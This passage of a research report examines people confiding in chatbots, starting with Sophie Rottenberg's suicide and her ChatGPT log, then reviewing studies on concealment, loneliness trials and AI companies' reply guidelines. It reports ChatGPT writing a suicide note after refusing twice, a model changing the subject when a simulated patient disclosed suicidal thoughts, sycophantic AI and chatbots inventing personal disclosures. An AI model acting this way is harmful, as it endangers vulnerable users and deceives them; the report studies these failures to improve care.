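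Most of what Rottenberg asked ChatGPT was ordinary, such as requests for recipes, help with job applications and names for a puppy. But she had also given it a prompt, popular on Reddit, that made it act as a therapist called Harry, and through the autumn and winter she kept asking it about anxiety, sleep and medication. She told it that she had intermittent suicidal thoughts that were getting in the way of her recovery. In early November she wrote that she was planning to kill herself after Thanksgiving, but didn't want to because of what it would do to her family. She also told it that she was seeing a therapist and was not being truthful with her. She wrote that she had not opened up to anyone about her suicidal thoughts and did not plan to.

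Her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Her parents knew that she was anxious and not sleeping, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. They had taken her into their home, found her the therapist and arranged medical appointments. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself.

In December, about two months before her death, she also told her parents that she was suicidal. But she described the crisis as temporary, said she was committed to living and told them not to worry. She had no history of mental illness that might have made them doubt this. She told only ChatGPT how serious the danger was and how long it had lasted.

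Much of the chatbot's advice was sound. Its replies urged her to contact someone immediately, see a professional, consider medication, list emergency contacts and write a safety plan, which sets out what to do when suicidal thoughts get stronger. They also gave her 988, the number people can call or text to reach the American crisis line, and recommended morning light, drinking water and breathing exercises. Nobody knows how much of this advice she followed. When she asked for help with a suicide note, ChatGPT refused twice and complied the third time.

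### What clinicians found missing

NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity and had struggled with suicidal thoughts herself as a young adult. She thought the chatbot had responded to Rottenberg's requests but not to her state of mind. If someone who is suicidal asks for a better morning routine, a chatbot can provide a good one. Whiteside would have first asked when the suicidal thoughts had come that day and what had happened just before, because the answers show what sets them off.

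She also saw shame throughout the conversations, which the chatbot neither recognised nor questioned. When Rottenberg wrote that she was hiding her thoughts from her therapist, the natural response was to ask why. The chatbot could then have explained that many people in her position had found someone to trust after thinking it impossible, and helped her work out what to say to her therapist or parents. Telling Rottenberg to seek professional help was of limited use because she already had a therapist and was misleading her.

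Reiley, who isn't a clinician, similarly complains that the chatbot did not carry out a risk assessment (the questions therapists use to judge how likely someone is to attempt suicide) and did not challenge her daughter's harsh judgments of herself. Rottenberg was more honest with ChatGPT than with her therapist, so it might have got truer answers to the standard questions. But a therapist can act on alarming answers, whereas nobody would have seen the ones she gave ChatGPT. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, argues that people who intend to kill themselves need a connection to a trained human, which a list of suggestions doesn't provide.

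These clinicians judged the replies knowing the outcome, which makes warning signs easier to see. But Rottenberg had stated her intention outright, so recognising the danger did not take much hindsight. Their criticism also applies to the ChatGPT of 2024 and early 2025. Experts interviewed for *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) thought general chatbots had become much safer since then, and OpenAI has added an optional feature, Trusted Contact, that can alert a person the user chooses.

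### Her mother's argument

Reiley does not believe that ChatGPT caused her daughter's death. Her claim is about displacement. In the essay, she argues that AI catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst and helped her build a "black box" around her distress. Without the chatbot, she told NPR, more would have spilled over into her daughter's relationships with real people, and "she might be alive today." Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

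1. Sophie told the chatbot more about her suicidal thoughts than she told any person.
2. Having somewhere to put them made it easier to seem well to everyone else.
3. Without the chatbot, she would have told more to her friend, her therapist or her parents.
4. They would then have understood the danger and acted.
5. What they did might have kept her alive.

The log and the fact that Sophie's therapist didn't know establish the first step. The second is plausible but hard to check, because the log records what Sophie wrote and not whether writing it relieved her need to talk. The last two are reasonable, given that she lived with attentive parents and had a therapist. Reiley claims only that her daughter might have lived, and accepts that nobody can know whether hospital treatment, for example, would have saved her.

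The serious dispute is whether Sophie would have told anyone more if ChatGPT had not existed. Her conversation with her parents in December is evidence on both sides. It shows that she could raise the subject with them, so telling them more was possible. Some people take time to disclose suicidal thoughts. In *They’ll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, clinicians describe military clients who denied such thoughts at first and talked about them several sessions later, once they knew the therapist better. With no other outlet, Sophie might have gone back to her parents in January and told them the rest.

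But when she did tell them, her first concern was to reassure them. That looks more like a wish to protect her family than a lack of need to talk, and she would have had the same wish without a chatbot. Reiley suggests that her daughter may also have kept things from her therapist for fear of being committed to hospital, and she told NPR how ashamed her daughter had been of falling apart. ChatGPT created none of these reasons for staying silent, and it repeatedly encouraged her to talk to people.

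Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specialises in helping suicidal people, responded to the essay in *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025). At 25 she had written a suicide note that her parents never had reason to read. She had kept her suicidal thoughts secret so that they would not blame themselves for failing to stop her. She thinks it unfair to blame ChatGPT for Sophie's secrecy, since people confided suicidal thoughts to diaries and unsent letters long before chatbots existed.

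Freedenthal acknowledges that a diary does not reply. A chatbot's sympathetic replies might satisfy the need to be heard much better than a diary can, and so displace more conversations with other people. But a chatbot can also tell the user to call a friend.

In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 56 per cent of people in care and 81 per cent of those without it agreed that AI substitutes for some support they would otherwise seek from another person or a professional. This is the most direct evidence for Reiley's view, but "some support" could mean just complaining about work, and respondents were guessing what they would otherwise have done. The researchers say their data can't show whether AI displaced human support or filled a gap where there was none.

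### How many people hide suicidal thoughts anyway

Many young people kept suicidal thoughts from their therapists before ChatGPT existed, so Sophie's silence may not need a special explanation. In October 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year (*Non-disclosing youth*, 2022). Thirty-nine per cent had never told the professional about the thoughts.

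Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues asked 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had ever had suicidal thoughts whether they had ever concealed those thoughts from a doctor or clinician, or denied having them (*Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, 2025). The share who said yes ranged from 7.2 per cent in Taiwan to 48.2 per cent in the United States. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* cites a study in which 51.5 per cent of psychiatric inpatients withheld some information about suicidal thoughts on admission.

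These rates measure different things. Someone who lied to a doctor once and told a therapist everything the next week would count as concealing in the international study, but not in the Australian one. Part of the gap between Taiwan and the United States could also come from differences in how often people see a clinician who asks about suicidal thoughts.

The reasons people gave closely resemble those of chatbot users. Of the 191 young Australians who had not told their clinician, 133 (about 70 per cent) worried that what they said would not stay confidential. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber found in *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) that 70 per cent of 66 American therapy clients had hidden their suicidal thoughts for fear of practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital against their will. A simpler obstacle, reported by 61 of the Australians, was that their clinician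 had never asked.

Asking people about suicidal thoughts does not always reveal them either. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study from Joseph Obegi's review of research on denial. Nearly 60 per cent of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them to a telephone interviewer less than a day later. Some may have felt better by then, because suicidal thoughts can come and go quickly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large share. On Speaking of Suicide, Freedenthal estimates that about two-thirds of people who died by suicide had denied having suicidal thoughts in the week before their death. Obegi's review put the share at half, but Freedenthal gave larger studies more weight.

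However, many people who hide suicidal thoughts from a clinician do tell someone else, which gives Reiley's argument more support. Of the 191 Australians who had not told their clinician, 111 had told somebody else. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,074 adults in five states who had had suicidal thoughts at some time in their lives. It was conducted in spring 2022, also before ChatGPT, and 75.6 per cent had told someone. Of those who had, 65.5 per cent had told a friend, partner or relative and 34.8 per cent a mental health professional. So it was reasonable for Reiley to expect that her daughter would have told somebody, and in fact she did. The surveys recorded whether people had ever told anyone, but not whether they had told the whole truth.

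### What evidence could decide the matter

High rates of concealment before chatbots make it quite possible that Sophie would have hidden her thoughts anyway. They can't show that chatbots make no difference, because a chatbot could add to a problem that was already common. Suppose that 39 per cent of people with suicidal thoughts hid them from a therapist before chatbots, that 45 per cent do so now, and that chatbots are the only reason for the change. Then for a person who is hiding them today, the chance that the chatbot made the difference is at least

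$$\frac{0.45 - 0.39}{0.45} \approx 0.13.$$

The 13 per cent figure is a minimum because chatbots may also persuade some people to speak. If they do, the six-point rise is the share of people silenced minus the share persuaded, and more than 13 per cent of those now silent would have talked without a chatbot. In this example displacement does harm, but most people who confide in a chatbot and deceive their therapist would have deceived the therapist anyway.

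Nobody knows the current figure. Repeating the Australian survey could show whether concealment has risen, but only 490 people answered the original question about telling a clinician, so even an enormous new survey would have slightly less than an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 39 to 45 per cent. Much else has also changed since 2020, including how freely young people talk about mental health.

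It would be better to follow the same people over time. Researchers could ask them every few days whether they had told a chatbot, a friend or a professional about suicidal thoughts, then see whether confiding in a chatbot usually came before more human contact or less. But a bad week might lead people to talk to everyone, which would make it look as if chatbots encouraged disclosure. One of the more hopeful results from Varadarajan and colleagues has a similar problem. People whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted (an odds ratio of 2.00), while suggestions of professional help showed no such link. The suggestions may have prompted the contact, or chatbots may more often suggest contacting friends to people who mention having them.

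Only random assignment would deal with this properly. Trials on loneliness have randomly assigned people to use chatbots, but they provide only indirect evidence about the disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Researchers could recruit people with suicidal thoughts who don't yet use a chatbot for support, since it would be hard to justify taking one away from someone who relies on it to stay safe. They could give all the participants proper crisis care and randomly assign them to a chatbot or a private journal. People with the journal should tell others more if a chatbot's sympathetic replies relieve the need to talk, and less if finding the words with a chatbot works as a rehearsal. A third group could use a chatbot that asks what makes it hard to tell someone and offers to help plan the conversation, as Whiteside wanted.

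Such a trial would have to measure how much people disclosed, perhaps by comparing what they told the chatbot or journal with what a relative or therapist knew. If researchers asked only whether people had told someone, they would count Sophie's conversation with her parents in December as a success.

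## Whether talking to chatbots leaves people lonelier

Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes that Sophie, before her death, told ChatGPT things she would otherwise have told other people. One case can't show how common this is. But if chatbots often replace human company, people who start confiding in them should become lonelier, and researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to confide in one. People usually feel better just after talking to a chatbot, but weeks later most trials find them no less lonely than a comparison group, and the largest trial found them lonelier.

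Loneliness is the feeling of having less company or closeness than one wants. Someone can feel lonely at a party but not on a holiday alone, so the better studies measure both loneliness and contact with other people, for example by counting meals eaten alone. Neither measure shows whether participants confided in anyone.

### Relief after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known favourable result. In one experiment, people felt less lonely after 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, and it helped about as much as talking to another person, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. A helpful chatbot without the empathy reduced loneliness a little, and one prompted to be useless had no effect. This last result suggests that the improvement didn't come simply from asking people to rate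 their feelings twice in half an hour. In another experiment, participants talked to the human-like chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week and again felt less lonely.

These ratings measure how lonely people feel around the time of a conversation. Most of the less favourable trials used questionnaires about life in general, which people filled in weeks later. If a chat lowers someone's loneliness by 8 points on a 100-point scale for two hours, the average drop over 16 waking hours is one point, which a general questionnaire would hardly detect. A chatbot could therefore relieve loneliness every evening and still leave people about as lonely as before at the end of the month.

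### Two to four weeks later

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, measured relief and lasting change. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted with Sam, a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend. Others texted with a first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

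According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam, a chatbot, than after journaling. But only those who texted another student had improved on a standard loneliness scale by the end. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that they improved by around 9 per cent.

Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, so a lack of empathy in the messages can't explain the difference. But a fellow student can become a friend, and students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study. The journal writers were the least likely. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a new acquaintance, but not that it causes harm, since Sam's users did no worse than people who wrote a sentence a day.

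A much larger British trial also found a short-lived lift in mood. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, expressed feelings and took a personal interest in the user. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British politics.

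The warmer versions improved people's mood more than the colder ones, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect shrank over the month. Warmth made no detectable difference to a combined score for loneliness and social connection (0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10). Participants grew more attached to the model, becoming sadder each week about their conversations ending, even though they felt less understood.

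People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06 standard deviations). But they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the model only once, so this difference doesn't mean the conversations harmed them. The people who discussed politics seemed a little better off than that group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations have an opportunity cost, although they didn't randomly assign people to a single conversation or a month of conversations.

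The three-week trial of a companion chatbot described in the first section found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, compared with a task that did not involve AI.

### Twelve thousand adults in France

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), a CESifo working paper, describes the largest experiment. The researchers randomly assigned half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. People in the first group found the conversations pleasant, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. They also spent less time with friends and family, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which gives the total number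 of participants as 12,365.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), an analysis plan written before the experiment began, set out two predictions. People might see more of their friends if AI helped them cope, but they would see less of them and eat alone more often if it was a comfortable alternative to company. The results favour the second prediction. Because the researchers had written down both, they could not simply choose whichever explanation suited the data.

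The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and in such a large sample a tiny effect can be statistically significant. For two equal groups with *N* people in total, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 2/√*N* standard deviations. The plan assumed that 8,000 people would finish. The smallest effect that the trial would then detect four times out of five is

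$$(1.96 + 0.84)\times\frac{2}{\sqrt{8000}} \approx 0.06,$$

where 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance and 0.84 provides the four-in-five chance. With an effect of 0.06, if one person from each group were picked at random, the one assigned to talk to AI would be the lonelier in about 52 pairs out of 100. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the average effect was harmful and weak evidence that it was large.

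However, the published average includes people who ignored the instructions. If only half of those assigned to talk to AI did so, and the rest were unaffected, the effect on those who took part would be twice that average. Participants counted their own days of conversation. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), people in the comparison group also continued their usual AI use and privately noted any days when it was personal.

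The experiment can't show why people became lonelier. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a chatbot might "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and so make someone less inclined to call a friend. But being told to discuss their worries every day could make people brood even without a chatbot. A third group, assigned to write about their concerns in a diary, would have helped to separate the chatbot's effect from the instruction's.

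The participants also had not asked for these conversations. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people rated an AI's support above a human's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. People who seek out a chatbot may therefore benefit more than people who are told to use one for a study.

### Personal conversations and heavy use

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies that many people cite as evidence that ChatGPT makes users lonely. One was a four-week trial in which 981 participants used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Every week, participants reported their loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and any problematic use.

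People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, though its advantage faded among heavy users. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results can show which kinds of use are better or worse, but not whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one.

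The trial result that attracted the most attention was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The Star's *Generative AI* (2025), for example, reported that feelings of loneliness rise with the number of interactions. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the five-minute minimum, so this comparison was not randomized. Somebody whose friends are away for the month will be lonelier and also have more time to chat. The companion study, which combined an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with user surveys, has the same limitation.

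The findings on conversation topics are more reliable because the researchers assigned the topics. They fit the French and British results, since in all three trials regularly discussing personal matters with AI led to slightly worse outcomes than the alternative. In the British trial, however, the difference was in emotional health, a measure combining depression, anxiety and general well-being, rather than in loneliness.

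### Two weeks without AI

Taking chatbots away from people who already use them is another way to test the effect. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Of those in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81 per cent had kept to the rules.

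During those two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group (*p* = 0.028). People also reported interacting with more people in person and having more social support. Their working hours did not change noticeably. The abstract describes an increase in time spent socialising. The average difference over the period was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077), but the day-to-day widening of the gap between the groups was.

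This differs slightly from displacement as this report defines it, because few participants had been confiding in ChatGPT. Most used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the collected conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Without AI, some asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. Practical exchanges like these can lead to more personal conversations, so people who lose many of them might have fewer chances to confide. The researchers did not track whether that happened.

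Participants knew what they were giving up, and some may have expected to see more people or made an effort to do so. But if they had only been telling the researchers what the researchers wanted to hear, they would probably have reported a better mood too, and they did not. Dropout is a bigger concern. About 26 per cent of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. If the most sociable people in the one-day group were the most likely to drop out, the group would seem lonelier than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for dropout, but no adjustment can fully account for unmeasured differences.

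Two weeks after the break ended, people who had taken it were still less lonely (a difference of 0.16), although the groups did not differ significantly in how much they used ChatGPT, according to the usage records people shared. Those who took the break may have revived habits, such as calling a friend, that lasted once AI was available again. The break may also have affected how people answered questions about loneliness, apart from any effect of AI itself.

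The time people usually spent using AI made no difference to how much they benefited from the break. That counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which each hour with a chatbot is an hour lost to friends. People who had held their accounts longer benefited more. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI had become part of their routines.

### Companion users who disclose more

None of these trials focused on people who had chosen a chatbot as a companion. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Their paper is a later version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, whose measures of disclosure appear in the first section. Of these studies, it deals most directly with self-disclosure, though it isn't an experiment.

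People who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots had lower well-being than other users (coefficient −0.48, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The link was stronger among those who disclosed more (interaction term −0.38, interval −0.63 to −0.14). But among users as a whole, more intensive use went with higher well-being, so the results don't show that heavy users are generally unhappy.

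Only 11.8 per cent of participants, about 133 people, chose companionship as their main reason, so the finding about disclosure depends on how well-being varied within a fairly small group. The disclosure scale also measured how comfortable people were with sharing, not how much they had shared.

The researchers also obtained 4,664 chat sessions from 237 participants. Emotional and social support featured in 80.3 per cent of the sessions, and romantic role-play in 68.0 per cent. The first category included everyday personal challenges and health worries as well as serious distress, so the 80.3 per cent figure doesn't measure how many sessions involved somebody in crisis.

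One explanation for the link is that confiding in a companion chatbot lowers well-being, perhaps because it replaces conversations that would have brought practical help or strengthened a friendship. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) takes this view, arguing that disclosure to a chatbot has the opposite effect to disclosure between people. But low well-being could equally lead people to confide in chatbots. Someone whose marriage is failing has low well-being, a reason to look for company and a lot to disclose. Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and disclosed more to them, as one would expect if isolation came first.

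A follow-up about a year later only partly resolved this. In *Living with AI Companions*, 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users answered a second survey. How much they had disclosed in the first survey did not directly predict their later well-being, once the researchers took account of their earlier well-being and current disclosure. People who were disclosing more at follow-up spent less time with others in person (−0.15), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives the part of the link between disclosure and well-being that could run through human contact:

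$$-0.15 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02.$$

The abstract describes lower human contact as the main explanation for the link, but by these estimates contact accounts for only about 30 per cent of it. The link that remained after accounting for contact was −0.05, which was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is zero. The researchers also asked about human contact only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell after people began confiding in chatbots.

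Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they found evidence only that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Both effects could be real, but the study does not firmly establish either because the results depend on the measure used.

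### Whom people told afterwards

To test directly whether confiding in a chatbot replaces confiding in people (displacement) or serves as practice for it (rehearsal), researchers would have to record what users later told other people. The trials with several weeks of follow-up mostly used less specific measures.

| Trial | Comparison group | Loneliness | What it recorded about other people |
|---|---|---|---|
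| Li and colleagues | Texted a student, or kept a journal | Lower only after texting a student | Whether pairs kept texting |
| Kirk and colleagues | Colder versions of the AI | No detectable difference | Social connectedness |
| Fréget and colleagues | Carried on as usual | Higher with AI | Meals alone, meetings, having someone to rely on |
| OpenAI and MIT Media Lab | Other kinds of chatbot use | Slightly higher with personal topics | Amount of socialising |
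| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI for one day | Lower without AI | Number of people, time, support, written accounts |

The closest measures are those of connectedness and support. Kirk's and Zhao's teams both used the Lubben scale, which measures, among other things, how many friends and relatives people feel at ease talking to about private matters, but not whether they confide in them. In the written accounts Zhao's team collected, 7.7 per cent of responses mentioned turning to people for help or interaction that the participant would otherwise have sought from AI. This is direct evidence that AI use displaces contact with people, though mostly for practical questions rather than secrets.

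*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether a chatbot relieves the need to talk. In the study, 592 people described a personal situation and named the friend, partner or relative they would normally consult. They then discussed it with either a sycophantic AI, which affirmed whatever they thought, or a neutral one. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI were more likely to feel that they had already discussed the matter enough (*d* = 0.26). They also expected that it would take more effort to make the person they had named understand (*d* = 0.18).

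The displacement account predicts the first of these effects, though it is small. The researchers did not check whether participants later called their friend. Because both groups talked to an AI, the experiment measures the added effect of flattery but can't show the effect of talking to a chatbot at all. A neutral chatbot might leave people as ready to talk to a friend as before, or more so.

In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 participants, people assigned to a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their social lives than those assigned to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, but they might have confided in them less.

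The evidence that talking to a chatbot can serve as rehearsal for talking to people consists mostly of personal accounts. One young adult in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* used AI to outline how to explain her feelings to her family. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines accounts of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, one user practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the courage to tell a crush. Other users in the same study felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or pursuing relationships offline. These accounts show that both outcomes occur, but not how often, and people who rehearsed a conversation but then lost their nerve may be less likely to report it.

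A trial like the French one could test this at little extra cost. Before assigning participants to groups, researchers could ask them all to write down one worry they had not told anybody, and four weeks later ask whom they had told and how much. Adding a diary group, which the French trial lacked, would show whether putting the worry into words was enough or whether getting a reply mattered.

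## How a model should reply to a confidence

People are already confiding in chatbots, so the companies that make them can't wait for such a trial before deciding how hard a model should try to draw people out and what it should say once somebody has confided in it. Researchers have run experiments on drawing people out, but for the reply itself, designers depend much more on clinicians' opinions and the companies' own tests.

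### Ways of drawing people out

Appearance is the simplest thing to change. *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Schlögl, Stock and Groth, 2023) describes an experiment in which 178 people answered a text chatbot's questions. Some saw a small stylised photo of a woman next to the messages, and others saw a picture of a robot or a plain circle. People who saw the woman gave longer and more detailed answers, especially about their greatest fear.

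In several earlier experiments, people told an animated face less than they told plain text or a voice. A still photo may make a chatbot seem friendlier without making anyone feel watched. Most fears are also not very shameful, so these participants had less reason to hide their answers. Schlögl adds that 15.15 per cent of people who saw the robot skipped or dodged a question, compared with 11.54 per cent for the circle and 10.00 per cent for the woman. Those percentages would fit 10 of 66 people, 6 of 52 and 6 of 60, and chance could easily explain that difference.

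Cox suggests that a chatbot's perfect recall could make users feel known, but it can also raise privacy concerns and make them feel judged. In one of Cox's studies, a user of a chatbot that forgot everything between sessions felt unjudged and compared using it to keeping a journal. But forgetting is a drawback when someone is in danger. If a user mentions a suicide plan in March and asks for help with sleep in April, a chatbot without memory can't connect the two.

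There is little evidence that follow-up questions get people to say more, though they plausibly do. In *A Robot That Listens*, a robot that followed up on people's answers did not clearly get them to say more. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), a language model and human clinicians interviewed simulated patients, and the model elicited more of the facts that the researchers had given the patients. Simulated patients feel no shame, so this is evidence that the model was thorough, not that it made anyone more candid.

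The most studied method is reciprocal disclosure, in which the machine first "shares" something of its own. This led people to disclose more in several studies, including Youngme Moon's *Intimate Exchanges* (2000) and later ones on spoken dialogue systems, signing up users by chat and encouraging deep disclosure to a chatbot. Cox, who lists these studies, doesn't give the size of the effect.

A machine's disclosure may prompt people to confide in it for at least two reasons. They may feel that they owe a confidence in return, even to a machine. Or the disclosure may show them what kind of answer is acceptable, as a sample answer on a form does. The difference matters to designers because only the first reason depends on people treating the machine as someone with something to confide.

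### When to ask for more

The best argument for drawing people out is that nobody can respond to a danger they don't know about. Some clinicians never ask about suicidal thoughts, but a chatbot could ask every time, at any hour.

A disclosure is only useful if the model responds sensibly. In the psychiatric intake study, the model noticed safety concerns more often than the clinicians did, but it properly described the concerns it noticed less than half as often as they did. The comparison is rough, because only 12 of the 21 clinicians who agreed to take part finished the experiment. In most runs, the simulated patient disclosed passive suicidal thoughts (wishing to be dead, without a plan to act) and the model changed the subject. That is a serious failure whatever the clinicians did. Someone who discloses such thoughts and is then asked about their appetite might reasonably decide not to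 mention them again.

Reciprocal disclosure can also be dishonest. A chatbot has never had a bad winter or a difficult father, so if it claims to have had one to encourage the user, it is lying. Such remarks are meant to make the user feel less alone. Some users surely take them as a manner of speaking because they know they are talking to a machine, but those users have little reason to feel less alone.

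A chatbot can reciprocate by disclosing true things about itself, such as that it may have misunderstood. Cox proposes that chatbots express uncertainty about what the user means and ask for clarification. A chatbot can also pass on what real people have said. Cox describes a study by Sien and McGrenere in which people who had expected others to judge them felt less anxious, and more open to support, after reading concrete stories about other people's mental health. If reciprocal disclosure works by showing people what they can say, such stories should have the same effect without any pretence.

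Cox also suggests showing users a chatbot's reasoning, including a line stating that it will not judge them. This seems riskier to me than asking for clarification. If designers write the line to make people talk, it is a persuasive message presented as a private thought.

The other objection is commercial, because people come to like those they confide in, and a user who likes a chatbot will probably come back. The worry about business use of these methods is an old one, since Moon's study in the *Journal of Consumer Research* already had a subtitle about using computers to elicit self-disclosure from consumers. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders will find this hard to check from transcripts, because a chatbot designed to keep users coming back could ask "How did that make you feel?"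 just as one designed to help them would.

A reasonable rule is for a chatbot to ask a question only if different answers would lead it to give different help. The rule clearly allows "Are you safe tonight?" but usually excludes "What is your most painful memory?", because the chatbot would respond to any answer with much the same sympathy, and the main result would be a stronger attachment. The rule won't settle every case, since people sometimes need to talk before they know what help they want, but it at least requires the designer to explain what the answer is for.

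### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, the model should acknowledge a distressed user's feelings, help them explore what they are experiencing and, where appropriate, offer crisis resources. It should not judge, diagnose or pretend to know what the user is going through, and it should never change the subject or end the conversation.

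OpenAI gives the example of an American user who feels they have let everyone down again and might kill themselves. The approved reply expresses sympathy, suggests contacting someone the user trusts, and gives a phone number and a text line. OpenAI rejects three other replies: a disclaimer followed by a hotline number, advice to be positive, and an attempt to change the subject.

The approved reply contains no question, so a model could copy it and never ask whether the user was in danger that night or why they had told nobody. OpenAI's general instruction does tell models to explore the user's experience, but examples probably influence what developers and graders look for.

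Under a separate rule on reliance, the model may not have any relationship with the user that undermines their "capacity or desire" for human ones. It can tell a lonely user that it is there to talk, but not that it wishes it could hold them. If a user wants to stop talking to all their friends, it should suggest telling the friends how the user feels, and not present itself as the better listener. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines emotional reliance as unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. This is close to displacement. Encouraging offline relationships is also one of OpenAI's four guiding commitments for users under 18.

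The rule on real-world ties is at the "root" level, which neither users nor developers can override, while the advice on supporting people in distress is a "user" level default, which they can override explicitly. A user could, for instance, ask the model to stop offering crisis numbers. Root-level rules would still cover behaviour that could cause direct physical harm, but this leaves some room for prompts like the one Sophie Rottenberg used to turn ChatGPT into a therapist called Harry.

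In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

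*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage that is relevant to secrets. OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might feel on reflection and to raise this with them, but not to treat its prediction as a decision they have already made. So if somebody is hiding suicidal thoughts from a partner, the model could mention that they might later be glad the partner knew, but it shouldn't pretend that they have agreed to tell the partner.

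Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The older example has the same weakness. Hardly anyone would defend telling a suicidal person to cheer up, so rejecting that reply gives little guidance on how long to keep talking or how often to mention a hotline.

Anthropic wants its model Claude to respond to suicidal thoughts with compassion and, where possible, to point people towards human support, including friends, family, helplines and professionals. Its general account of how Claude should behave, which it calls a constitution, gives reasons more often than rules. When Anthropic announced the constitution, it mentioned balancing honesty with compassion as one of the difficult trade-offs the document covers.

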